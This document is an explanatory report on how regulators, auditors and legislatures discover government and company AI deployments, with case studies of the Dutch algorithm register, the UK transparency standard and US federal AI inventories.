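# How AI oversight bodies find out about deployments they are meant to oversee

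## What oversight bodies need to know and how they can learn it

An AI oversight body is an institution legally or formally assigned to supervise AI systems that other people run. Regulators, data protection commissioners, public auditors and city councils all do this work, but their powers differ widely. Some can fine a company or order it to switch a system off, while others can only publish advice, but all of them need to know that a system exists before they can use their powers on it.

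Reporting has lagged behind deployment. Deployment here means putting an AI system to real use, whether for the public, inside a government agency or inside the company that built it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed 36 governments and found that 35 used AI in at least one area. Three had a compulsory central list of those uses, as Das and Guha report in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026). Another ten had a list that agencies could contribute to voluntarily.

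### Why a system can stay out of sight

A program that sorts benefit claims is harder to notice than a power station, which has a visible chimney and a planning application. The program runs on computers the office already had, and a claimant who gets a letter asking for more documents cannot tell whether an official or the program selected her file.

A public body would normally notice new software when buying it. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities and found that much AI bypasses the usual purchasing process. Large purchases go through a tender, a contract negotiation and often a technical review. In many of the cities, however, staff could buy anything below a set price with a city payment card, and free tools, cheap subscriptions and donated systems all fell below that price.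 One city paid $5 for a trial of generative AI. The thresholds treat price as a sign of risk, but it is a poor one for AI. Another city avoided this gap by sending every deal with a supplier, including gifts, through central review. Purchasing checks also miss whatever an agency builds for itself. A government attorney quoted in *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024) described this as a significant obstacle in Brazil, where agencies develop most government AI products in-house.

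Governments also acquire AI inside larger products. Johnson and colleagues heard of suppliers adding AI features under existing city contracts, and of cities that struggled to turn those features off. At a panel described in StateTech's *State and Local Security Leaders Share How They Handle Vendor AI Use* (2026), a JPMorgan Chase executive advised governments to assume that every cloud service contains AI. The congressional audit agency GAO found that some US federal agencies buy AI as a continuing service, in which the supplier provides outputs rather than software. Even the agency using such a system may know little about it. Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* quotes an official involved in the US federal inventory of AI systems as saying of suppliers that "a lot of the time we don't know what they're doing".

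Approving a product once is not enough, because the product keeps changing. According to StateTech, GovRAMP, a programme that vets cloud products for US state and local governments, treats adding generative AI to the part of a product that handles an agency's data as a significant change and notifies the participating agencies. Without a rule like this, an agency may discover the new feature by accident, and its oversight body may find out even later.

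Oversight bodies can miss deployments even when no one is hiding them. *AI Procurement Checklists* reports that, according to officials, some agencies did not know that the checklists existed or that they applied to them. Visibility is probably worst for internal deployment, where a company uses an AI model inside the company, because there are no customers to notice anything odd.

### Five things an overseer may or may not know

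An overseer may know that a system exists, what people use it for, how well it performs, what has changed since the overseer last checked, and what has gone wrong. Knowing one of these things helps little in learning the next, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a city benefits office buys a tool that gives each claim a fraud score. The office lists the tool by its product name in the city's algorithm register, a public list of such systems. The city's auditor now knows that the tool exists, but not whether its scores stop payments automatically or only set the order in which caseworkers read the claims.

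Suppose an auditor learns that a caseworker reviews every claim flagged by a fraud-detection tool, and that the supplier advertises 91% accuracy. A tool could reach that figure by scoring 10,000 claims, 200 of them fraudulent, and flagging 1,000, of which 150 are fraudulent. It would have sorted 9,100 claims correctly, but 850 of the 1,000 it flagged would be honest. The auditor needs these counts to judge the tool's performance, and she can't work them out from the accuracy figure alone.

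In spring the supplier retrains the model on another city's claims. The register entry is still accurate, but the auditor's figures describe a version no longer in use. In autumn a man loses his rent money after the tool wrongly flags him. He has never heard of the tool, so he complains about his caseworker, and the office files the complaint as a clerical error. Anyone reading the complaint would learn that something had gone wrong, but not that the tool was involved.

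*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly divides information about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, into three kinds: how others integrate and use a model, how people use the applications built on it, and its impacts and incidents. This division starts from a model already known to exist, but an overseer of public agencies cannot take that knowledge for granted.

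Registers mostly supply the first kind of knowledge and some of the second. Das and Guha compared 8,368 records from registers and inventories covering 72 countries. Every register had fields for the system's name and the organisation responsible. Only two had a field for risks, and only two had one for outside evaluation.

### The channels

Knowledge reaches an overseer by eight main routes, which differ in who has to move first and when.

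| Channel | What happens | Who acts first | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register entry | An organisation describes its system in an algorithm register | The organisation | Usually during development, trial or use |
| Notification | An organisation tells the overseer, under a legal duty, about a system, a use or a change | The organisation | Before launch or after a change, depending on the law |
| Prior consultation | An organisation submits a planned use and waits for advice | The organisation | Before use starts |
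| Permit or filing | An organisation applies for permission or lodges documents with the authority | The organisation | Usually before launch or expansion |
| Incident report | An organisation reports harm, near-harm or a specified dangerous behaviour | The organisation | After the event |
| Information request | The overseer formally demands documents or answers | The overseer | Whenever it knows whom to ask |
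| Audit | An examiner inspects the system, its records or its results | The overseer, or an organisation under a duty to commission one | On a schedule or after a suspicion |
| Informal channel | A journalist, complainant, whistleblower or researcher reveals something, or it comes up in a routine meeting | Someone with no duty to report | At any time, often after harm |

Most of the formal channels depend on the organisation that runs the system. Their timing varies more than the official descriptions suggest. Among the records in Das and Guha's collection that state the system's stage, about half described systems in operation, 43.5% described systems in development or on trial, and just 0.3% described planned systems. Registers can therefore include a system before it is in full use, but hardly ever before development begins. Prior consultation is meant to come earlier and is usually based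 on an impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks that the planned system poses to people.

Incident reports have a different weakness, since an organisation can report only the incidents it notices. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. It adds that some harms are spread so thinly that neither the developer nor the user of a system may detect them, and only the people affected can reveal them. Legal duties to report are also narrow in scope and fragmented between jurisdictions, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) says that voluntary reporting depends on the reporter's motivation and is likely to fall short.

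An overseer can also make the first move by requesting information, which can yield far more detail than a register entry. But Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a regulator can demand code or test results only from a company it already knows to ask, about a system it has some reason to suspect. An audit of a named system has the same limit. Auditors can avoid it by searching a whole organisation for systems, but this costs much more.

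Much of what becomes known comes through informal channels. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from a public database. Internal monitoring had detected 24 of them, or 5%. The other 456 came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court proceedings. That figure certainly overstates the role of outsiders, because problems that a company finds and quietly fixes seldom enter a public database. The study also coded the cases largely by keyword. And because the 456 include incidents that regulators brought to light, the figure does not measure how regulators themselves learned of them.

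*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) introduced the terms political scientists use for two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, the US Congress would inspect agencies continually. In "fire alarm" oversight, it waits for whistleblowers, interest groups or constituents to come forward. The Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication* recounts the argument that Congress preferred the second kind because it takes less time and energy. Fire alarm oversight works less well for AI than it might seem, because people affected by a system may not know it was involved. The man who lost his rent money, for example, saw only a caseworker.

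Handling complaints can also take up the time that oversight bodies need to look for problems themselves. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency interviewed 70 people at data protection authorities in all 27 member states. According to its report *GDPR in practice* (2024), the law obliges these authorities to handle every complaint, including trivial ones, and some staff said this left no resources for investigations on their own initiative. Some also wanted better techniques for identifying who runs a digital service.

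### Questions to put to a reporting duty

Two laws can both contain a "duty to report" and leave overseers in very different positions. Five questions bring out the difference.

1. What is the trigger? A trigger is the condition that brings the duty into force, such as a level of risk, an amount of computing power used in training, or a harm. A duty that starts with harm cannot give early warning. The EU's AI Act, for example, bases its definition of a "serious incident" mainly on harm that has happened, and Sidhu and colleagues note that near misses fall outside it.

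2. Who judges whether a system meets the trigger? Often the organisation that would have to report decides for itself, an arrangement known as self-classification. A New York City law requires employers to commission a bias audit of certain hiring software, but employers have complete discretion to decide whether the law covers them, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains. In the law's first six months, nineteen audits appeared. The same problem returns after approval. Kwon and Casper describe rules under which the developer decides whether a change is "material" enough to report, so that a long run of small changes, each immaterial alone, may never set off the duty.

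3. By when must the report come? The AI Act allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. Many other duties call for periodic reports. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that these suffice for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and favours continuing visibility into how they behave.

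4. What happens to those who stay silent? A fine deters only if someone is likely to discover the silence. With a 1% chance of discovery, a fine of $1 million amounts to an expected cost of $10,000, perhaps less than the paperwork. An access condition works differently: it makes a permit, a market or a distribution channel depend on having reported first. Silence then has a price even if no inspector ever calls, provided that the organisation needs what lies behind the gate.

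5. Can the overseer check the report against an independent source? *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws its argument for outside verification from the tobacco industry, whose companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while publicly stressing doubt. An AI developer likewise knows more about its models than anyone else. A report that nobody can check gives the overseer the developer's account and little more.

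### Coverage, and why it needs an independent count

The plainest measure of a reporting duty is its coverage, the share of systems that ought to be reported that organisations have in fact reported:

coverage = reported systems ÷ systems that should have been reported

A register with 60 entries, all of which belong there, has 75% coverage if the duty applies to 80 systems but only 10% if it applies to 600. Nobody can tell from the register alone which is the case. Coverage can also fall while the register grows. If the register goes from 60 to 90 entries while the number of systems under the duty rises from 80 to 300, coverage drops from 75% to 30%. The count of nineteen New York audits has the same limit, because nobody can say how many audits were missing without knowing how many employers the law covered.

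The register cannot supply the second number because unreported systems do not appear in it. Thorough entries do not help, since they describe only the systems that somebody reported. Das and Guha found that Argentina's inventory had every field filled in for every record, but it included only five of the 23 kinds of information they looked for. The US inventory included 21, and its records filled in 54.9% of them on average.

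Comparing two lists at least shows that something is missing. The British government's register held 133 records, and Public Sector Tech Watch, a collection of cases from across Europe, held 135 for the United Kingdom. Das and Guha could match six records across the two lists. In Norway, where the overlap was greatest, they matched 48 records between lists of 179 and 65.

The two British lists can't give a reliable estimate of the total number of systems. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by netting it twice and counting how many tagged fish turn up again. For Britain, the same method would give 133 × 135 ÷ 6, or about 3,000 systems. But it assumes two independent samples of one population, and the two lists differ in what they include. Das and Guha also warn that differences in naming and timing may have hidden some matches, which would make the estimate too high.

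To get a usable count of AI systems, someone has to search for them, using the same definition of a reportable system as the reporting duty. Auditors can survey agencies directly, as they did in the Netherlands to count the government's AI systems. Contracts and payment records help, though they miss free tools and in-house software.

Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, tried a method that needs no cooperation from the government. They ran 3,068 documents from ten US and Chinese government-related sources through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. The signal was near zero in 2021, before chatbots were widely available, but by 2026 four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing. Such signs could reveal AI use missing from official lists such as the US federal inventory, which leaves out defence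 and intelligence uses. However, the detector can err, and its maker helped to fund the work. Signs of AI writing in a press release also don't show which tool was used, or whether a benefits office uses a fraud-scoring system. An auditor could use the method to decide which agencies to visit first, but would still have to count the systems there.

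## The Dutch algorithm register compared with an audit of government AI

The Netherlands has a national algorithm register, and its national auditor has separately counted government AI systems. The figure most often quoted for the register's coverage, 5%, comes from comparing the two, even though they don't cover the same things.

### A register without a legal duty

The register originated in the childcare benefits scandal. For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded their benefits back, which drove many of them into debt. Officials used a risk model to help choose which claims to check, and it gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. Parents had no way of knowing that a model had been used to select them. The government launched the register in early 2022, partly in response to a motion in parliament, according to a letter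 from the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). The register's main purpose is to inform citizens.

Public bodies write their own entries in the Algorithm Register. Each entry gives a short description of the algorithm, its category, any impact assessment and whether it is in use. For example, the health inspectorate's entry describes a decision tree that helps staff decide which new care providers to look at first. The inspectorate lists it as "impactful" and in use, with a data protection assessment. The auditor would not have counted the decision tree as AI, because people wrote its rules, but it still belongs in the register.

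"Impactful" algorithms are those that bring the government into direct contact with residents. *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024), by the transparency campaign group Open State Foundation, gives the examples of granting a benefit and issuing a parking fine. A separate category covers AI systems that count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

Britain and the United States have made their lists compulsory for many central government bodies, but no law requires Dutch bodies to use the Dutch register. Computable reported that a large majority of MPs voted for a non-binding motion demanding that central government register all new high-risk algorithms and assess their effects on human rights. In September 2025 the state secretary for digital affairs told parliament that a legal duty was not advisable, at least not yet, and that he preferred to develop standards that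 auditors could check. A director of the municipalities' association also opposed a duty but admitted that many municipalities were doing nothing, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes*. The AI Act will make registration of high-risk systems compulsory, but the EU has postponed those rules to December 2027.

The register has grown steadily, although organisations have no legal duty to publish in it. It held 675 descriptions at the start of 2025 and 1,450 on 5 June 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). By then 513 organisations had joined, though some had published nothing. Amsterdam had 69 entries and Maastricht had none. The small municipality of Asten had 13, while the nearby city of Eindhoven had six. Asten is unlikely to use twice as many algorithms as Eindhoven, so the difference probably reflects how diligently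 each municipality reports more than how many algorithms it uses.

### The Court of Audit's questionnaire

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examines central government and reports to parliament. For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), it sent a questionnaire to 70 central government organisations, chosen for their impact on citizens and businesses. The auditors asked each organisation to list the AI systems it was using and those it had experimented with in the past five years. They also asked for each system's description, status and results, and the risk class the organisation expected it to have under the AI Act. All 70 replied, and the auditors interviewed 11 of them in more depth.

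The organisations reported 433 systems, but only 120 were in use. Another 167 were experiments under way, 141 had ended, and the status of five was unknown. The police were the largest user, with 23 systems, followed by the benefits agency UWV with 10. Most organisations used three or fewer. About a third of the 433 affected citizens or businesses directly, including models used to select whom to check for fraud. Many of the others were for office work such as searching documents or transcribing speech.

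The court also reported that more than half of the systems, excluding those that had ended, had no demonstrable risk assessment. Of the remaining 287, organisations had assessed 132, had not assessed 81, and did not know whether they had assessed the other 74. Some explained that a pilot was at too early a stage to assess. But a third of the systems that organisations themselves considered high-risk also had no assessment.

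All of this is self-reported. The auditors followed up blank answers but did not check whether the lists were complete or correct. One interviewee thought there was a real chance that AI could come in unnoticed as part of other software. The auditors also left out military and national security systems and civil servants' use of chatbots on personal accounts, so 433 is probably too low a count of government AI. However, some of the entries may not really be systems. The state secretary later told MPs that most of the agriculture ministry's entries were experiments or explorations that had led to nothing practical.

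### What the 5% measures

The auditors found 22 of the 433 systems in the register:

22 ÷ 433 = 5.1%

This figure would be the register's coverage only if all 433 systems belonged there, and the court noted that they did not. Government policy asked organisations to register high-risk and impactful systems by the end of 2025, so nothing was overdue in October 2024. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), a record of questions from the lower house of parliament and the answers to them, MPs asked why the figure was so low. The state secretary replied that the study made it hard to estimate what share of the registrable systems was missing. He gave the example of an experiment that never affects a citizen or a business, which does not need an entry.

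He was right about the arithmetic. The court's own figures offer several other denominators, and the answer depends heavily on which one is used.

| Systems that should be registered | Number | Coverage if all 22 registered systems are among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything reported | 433 | 5% |
| In use or under experiment | 287 | 8% |
| Direct effect on citizens or businesses, including ended systems | 140 | 16% |
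| In use | 120 | 18% |
| In use or under experiment, and rated high-risk by the organisation | 30 | 73% |

The percentages in the last column are upper limits, because the court did not publish which 22 systems it had found. The register could therefore have held anywhere from none to most of the high-risk systems.

The government told MPs that UWV used four AI applications in serving its clients and that all four were in the register. By that count, the register covered all of UWV's systems that deal with clients, but 40% of the ten systems UWV had reported to the auditors. The other systems did internal work such as anonymising documents, and several were AI features in common office software. UWV had already removed three of the ten from its list because it had switched off the AI features, which were in products such as Jira and Trello.

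### The incentive to classify low

The denominator also depends on the organisation using or building a system, because that organisation decides whether the system is high-risk. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must meet strict requirements on data quality, accuracy, risk management and more. Limited-risk systems only have to meet transparency requirements, and minimal-risk systems have no extra requirements. An organisation can therefore save itself a lot of work by ranking its own systems low. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, the court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, said one problem is that "the government itself must assess the risks", and he called for some form of oversight and control.

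Of the 287 systems in use or under experiment, the organisations rated 155 as minimal risk, 60 as limited and 30 as high. They had no rating for the other 42. The Algemene Rekenkamer did not show that anyone had deliberately chosen too low a class, and many of the 155 may be harmless. Some ratings were rough. One organisation had provisionally put simple AI, and AI without outside effects, in the lowest class and expected some of its ratings to change. Three organisations had systems for comparing fingerprints. One rated its system as minimal risk, another as limited and the third as high. These differences may not be errors, because the Act classifies the use of a system rather than the technology, but someone would have to examine the three uses to find out.

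Underrating risk also makes coverage look better than it is. Suppose a ministry has 50 systems that are truly high-risk, but it rates only 30 of them as high-risk and registers those 30. It can report 100% coverage, although the true figure is 60%. If it moves ten more into the minimal class and registers the remaining 20, it can still report 100%, although true coverage has fallen to 40%. A coverage figure for high-risk systems therefore means little until someone outside the ministry has checked the ratings.

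MPs asked the state secretary how he would prevent low ratings. He answered that each organisation was responsible for classifying its own systems, with help from guidance documents, a working group of ministries, webinars and a consultation hour. He said supervisors under the AI Act would check the results later, but the government had not yet appointed them.

### Open State's 2%

Two months after the audit, Open State published a lower figure. On 2 December 2024 the register held 610 entries, and 286 of them were in the impactful category. Open State set these against an estimated 16,000 impactful algorithms across the whole Dutch public sector:

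1,600 organisations × 10 algorithms each = 16,000

286 ÷ 16,000 = 1.8%

The 16,000 is an estimate based on an average of ten algorithms per public body. The developers of a Dutch human rights assessment for algorithms, who know the field, estimated that average without a survey. They put the number at around five for smaller municipalities, around 20 for larger ones and perhaps 20 to 30 for agencies that carry out policy. Open State applied the average to every public body in the country and included algorithms still in development. It also left the register's 25 high-risk systems out of the 286, although the 16,000 was supposed to include such systems. Adding them raises the registered share only to 1.9%.

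The Court of Audit's 5% resembles Open State's estimate only by coincidence, though Open State cited it as a similar finding. The court counted AI systems in central government, including abandoned experiments. Open State's estimate covered impactful algorithms of every kind, and most of the register's entries came from municipalities.

The 2% is a loose estimate, but most impactful algorithms were very probably missing from the register at the end of 2024. If the average organisation had two impactful algorithms instead of ten, coverage would still be only 9%. To reach 50%, the average would have to be about one algorithm for every three organisations. Coverage also looks low among municipalities alone. They had published 430 entries, of which slightly more than half, or roughly 220, were impactful or high-risk. If each of the 342 municipalities had just five such algorithms, the total would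 be 1,710 and coverage about 13%.

### What has changed since

The government narrowed its promise as the deadline approached. According to Open State, all ministries promised in December 2023 that the register would be fully up to date in 2025. In October 2024, MPs asked whether it would include all impactful AI systems by the end of 2025. The state secretary answered in November that the ministries had promised to publish their high-risk systems by then. Several ministries later scheduled their other impactful algorithms for publication in 2026.

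The number of entries more than doubled between December 2024 and June 2026. Even if all 1,450 entries were impactful, they would cover only 9% of Open State's figure of 16,000, which is no more certain now than it was in December 2024.

The interior ministry also asked the government's internal audit service to test the quality and completeness of the entries. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) summarises the results, which came out in October 2026. The auditors examined 37 entries from ten central government organisations. Administrative details were nearly always in order, but the field for impact assessments was empty in two thirds of the entries. Where organisations had to give arguments for and against using an algorithm, they listed almost only advantages. Outsiders could not understand a third of the entries.

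The auditors also found that systems go missing from the register partly because five of the ten organisations had no procedure for registering algorithms they had bought. Two of them called this a blind spot. It was not always clear whether the developer or the user should register an algorithm. This gap could be large, since organisations had bought 83 of the 287 current systems (29%) in the Court of Audit's count.

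The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has coordinated the oversight of algorithms in the Netherlands since 2023. It has urged a new cabinet to invest in the register and in overseers' capacity. It observed that public bodies are often more open about AI than others, and that smaller organisations tend to lag behind. In November 2026 it criticised the Tax Administration for having examined only three of 100 algorithms so far, according to the headline of Drimble's *Belastingdienst hield tot dusverre slechts 3 van 100 algoritmes tegen het licht* (2026).

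### Do register entries lead to investigations?

The interior ministry wrote in 2025 that the register was increasingly useful to overseers, but it gave no example of an overseer opening a case because of an entry. Such cases may exist, since overseers do not always publish what prompted an inquiry. The Court of Audit sent out its own questionnaire to find AI systems rather than relying on the register. Direct questions have worked less well for Parliament. When MPs asked for a list of all AI systems used by the police, the state secretary referred them to the register, where the police had until the end of 2025 to publish their high-risk systems.

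An overseer relying on the register would miss an algorithm at the benefits office, the agency that now pays childcare benefits. Since 2022 the office has used it to find parents who may have to repay a large sum, so that it can offer them a personal adviser before they fall into debt. More than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024, most of them found by the algorithm. In May 2025 the Court of Audit reported serious flaws. Colleagues who investigate misuse could read advisers' notes of their conversations with parents, and the court worried that the office could use what parents had said against them. In December 2026 the office was still using the algorithm and had not yet registered it, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026).

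## Compulsory lists of government AI in the United Kingdom and the United States

Government policy requires the British list of government AI, and an Act of Congress requires the American one. Both lists started slowly. Auditors have since found systems missing from the American list, and one agency that published nothing for years.

### Which tools British departments must record

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template on which a public body describes a tool, how it works and its part in decisions. The government publishes the completed records on GOV.UK. The OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI* illustrates the need for such a standard with the 2020 exam algorithm, which estimated grades during the pandemic and unfairly favoured pupils at private schools.

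The government launched the standard in November 2021 for voluntary use and made records compulsory for all departments on 6 February 2024. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set out detailed rules that December. The rules also cover arm's-length bodies (public bodies that work at some distance from ministers) if they provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. Councils may publish records but don't have to. The rollout began with sixteen ministerial departments and the tax authority, followed by the remaining departments and arm's-length bodies.

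A department must publish a record for any tool that has a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect, or that interacts directly with the public. Scoring or sorting cases can count as significant influence, so a tool may be in scope even if an official makes the final decision. Scope depends more on how a tool is used than on its technology. Software that turns handwriting into text is out of scope in an archive but in scope on application forms, because misreading some applicants' handwriting could hurt their chances. Checking a passport applicant's face is in scope, but using face recognition to unlock an official's phone isn't. Departments also don't need to publish a record when civil servants use Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings.

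The duty begins when a tool reaches the pilot stage, but the policy sets no number of days within which the record must appear.

Officials must decide what to exempt by imagining that someone has requested the record under the Freedom of Information Act. They publish the whole record if they would release it all, omit or blur any details they would redact, and publish nothing if they would refuse to confirm or deny that the tool exists. According to the policy, this last case should be rare, but a reader of GOV.UK can't tell a secret tool from one that doesn't exist. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding details, since the government expects suppliers of such tools to accept openness. The Ministry of Defence was among the first departments covered, so a department isn't exempt merely because much of its work is secret.

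### What happens when a department does not publish

There is no fine for failing to publish a record. In an answer to Parliament in February 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the minister Ian Murray called the standard "a policy mandate rather than a legislative requirement". He said the government enforces it through spending controls, which require a team to commit to publishing a record before it receives money for a tool within scope. The government had added this condition a year earlier, according to PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025).

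This is a weak access condition because the team only has to promise a record and can receive the money before producing it. The condition also applies only when someone asks for money, so it can miss tools already in use, as well as the free and in-house tools that purchasing checks also miss.

The number of records rose slowly at first. Computer Weekly reported that there were seven in March 2024, when only eight of 32 organisations told the National Audit Office that they always or usually complied with the standard. A year later there were 33, and the House of Commons' Public Accounts Committee complained in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that too few departments were reporting openly, according to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit and penny-pinching*. The committee asked for an update within six months. TechMarketView's *Government AI response* (2025)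 described transparency standards as "moving at a glacial pace".

Publication then sped up. There were 59 records on 8 May 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The OECD article counted 125 in 2026, and Das and Guha's collection from the same year had 133. These totals overstate how much the departments themselves have published, because they include voluntary records from other bodies. Of 36 records that the Government Digital Service described as recent in May 2025, ten came from councils and devolved administrations, including one for a tool that helps Camden Council find tenants who are falling behind on rent.

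The government responded to the criticism mainly by setting a deadline. In its roadmap, *Working in the open*, the Government Digital Service committed to publishing records by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March of that year. The OECD article says the government met this target. However, the target excluded arm's-length bodies and relied on departments to find their own tools. For example, if a department had 20 tools that needed records but had identified only 12 by March, and it started using five more before December, it would meet the target by publishing records for 12 of its 25 tools, or 48%.

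The roadmap nevertheless describes the result as "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. Two months after the deadline, Murray told Parliament that no single compulsory mechanism counted all the AI tools in use across government. The statements can both be true, because he was referring to all AI tools and the target covered only those within scope.

The Government Digital Service's March 2026 evaluation assessed how well the published records increase public understanding of and trust in government algorithms. The evaluation could improve those records, but it can't identify missing ones.

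### The American inventory

President Trump ordered US federal agencies to list their AI in December 2020, and Congress put the requirement into law two years later. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies on the president's behalf, issues the instructions for the lists. Agencies list "use cases" (specific situations in which they use AI), so one product can have several entries.

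OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) covers a much wider range of AI uses than the British policy. Agencies must report uses that are planned, on trial, in operation or recently retired, whether they built or bought the AI and whether it stands alone or is part of a larger product. This includes internal office uses, and agencies should include a use when they are in doubt.

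The exclusions are also large. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies don't have to submit inventories, and other agencies leave out national security systems and most basic and applied research. OMB names 20 common uses, such as sorting email, drafting documents and summarising long reports, that an agency can report once for all its offices, though it must still list any high-impact use separately. If a caseworker asks a chatbot to summarise an applicant's file and nobody at the agency thinks of that as high-impact, it could be reported only under the general entry for summaries.

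OMB receives a fuller list than the public does. Agencies may withhold whatever freedom of information law protects, but they should remove only the sensitive details and publish the rest of the entry. OMB forbids agencies to withhold an entry to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking, or to avoid embarrassment. An agency that uses no AI has to tell OMB and post a notice on its website. This rule is useful because a missing list could otherwise mean either that the agency uses no AI or that it never reported.

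The consolidated US list for 2025, published in April 2026, had 3,611 uses of AI. About half (1,818) were deployed or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Reports differ on how much the list grew from 2024. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105%, from 1,757 uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%, which fits the 2,133 uses that FedScoop reported for 2024. The 1,757 figure is probably from an earlier version of the 2024 list.

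Even the 69% increase overstates how fast agencies took up AI. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which accounts for 28% of the government's total increase of 1,478. But NASA had begun to include research and development projects, and its spokeswoman told the news site that published *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that its actual use had not changed much.

### What the auditors found

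GAO, Congress's audit agency, has examined the inventories several times. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reviewed the 2022 inventories of 20 agencies, which together reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five agencies gave comprehensive information. The other 15 inventories had incomplete or inaccurate entries, and two included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

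GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), also covers AI missing from the agency's list. The auditors read documents and interviewed the officials responsible for systems that might belong on the list, and found that the IRS had left out several AI tools that its criminal investigators use to gather online information. In 2025 they had reported that the list lacked the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, including by biometrics. The IRS then began adding entries for ID.me.

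The IRS was late to add many other systems to its internal list. It had started 43 of them before it first published a list in August 2022 but did not add them until 2023 or later. In November 2022 it began work on a system for spotting employees and other users who might be a security threat, but did not list it until June 2025. Officials said the delays occurred because the definition of reportable AI kept changing and word of the requirements took time to spread through the agency.

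The auditors also found at least one fault in each of 62 entries. One entry described a model that the IRS had first used to choose tax returns for research audits. Two other units had since started using it to choose taxpayers to audit for suspected non-compliance, but the IRS still listed all three uses in one entry. The IRS argued that the uses had similar goals. GAO preferred separate entries, because a model may pose new risks when a different unit applies it to different taxpayers.

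Staff cuts made the list harder to maintain. In early 2025 the IRS suspended its quality reviews and accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. Officials said they preferred partial information to none. That seems reasonable, since an overseer who knows only that a system exists can at least ask about it.

Anyone relying on the public list would have missed many more AI uses than GAO did. In December 2024, the IRS published 49 uses, while its internal list had 107. By June 2025, the internal list had grown to 126. The IRS classed 65 of those as sensitive or as research that it need not publish.

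In May 2026, GAO reported that the Small Business Administration had published no list for the years 2021 to 2024. The finding appeared in a review of AI in small business programmes, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agency produced its first list in March 2026. Its officials could not explain the gap, citing missing documentation and staff turnover. GAO recommended that the agency write down who is responsible for reporting, and the agency agreed. OMB's instructions for 2025 set deadlines but no penalty for missing them.

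### How Mobile Fortify reached the list

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that US immigration agents use to identify people by their faces or fingerprints. Two agencies in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) use it: Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). An agent photographs someone, the app sends the image to CBP, and CBP's systems search government records for possible matches.

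| Date | Event | Days since first use |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2025 | ICE starts using the app | 0 |
| 26 June 2025 | The news site 404 Media reveals it | 37 |
| July 2025 | DHS's AI list still lacks the app | 42 to 72 |
| 28 January 2026 | The app appears in DHS's list | 253 |

The starting date comes from DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* (2025) reports that 404 Media relied on a leaked email in which ICE told its officers to use the app on people whose identity they did not know. The same project lists a DHS privacy screening document from February 2025, so some DHS officials knew of the app months before the public did. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) describes the January entry as new since DHS's disclosure the previous July.

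DHS kept to OMB's timetable. OMB first set a deadline of 2 December 2025 for publishing the lists, then moved it to 28 January 2026 because of a government shutdown. Even the original deadline fell 196 days after ICE started using the app. OMB encourages agencies to update their lists during the year but requires a full inventory only once a year. If agencies launched systems evenly through the year and always reported on time, the average system would still be in use for six months before the public could read about it.

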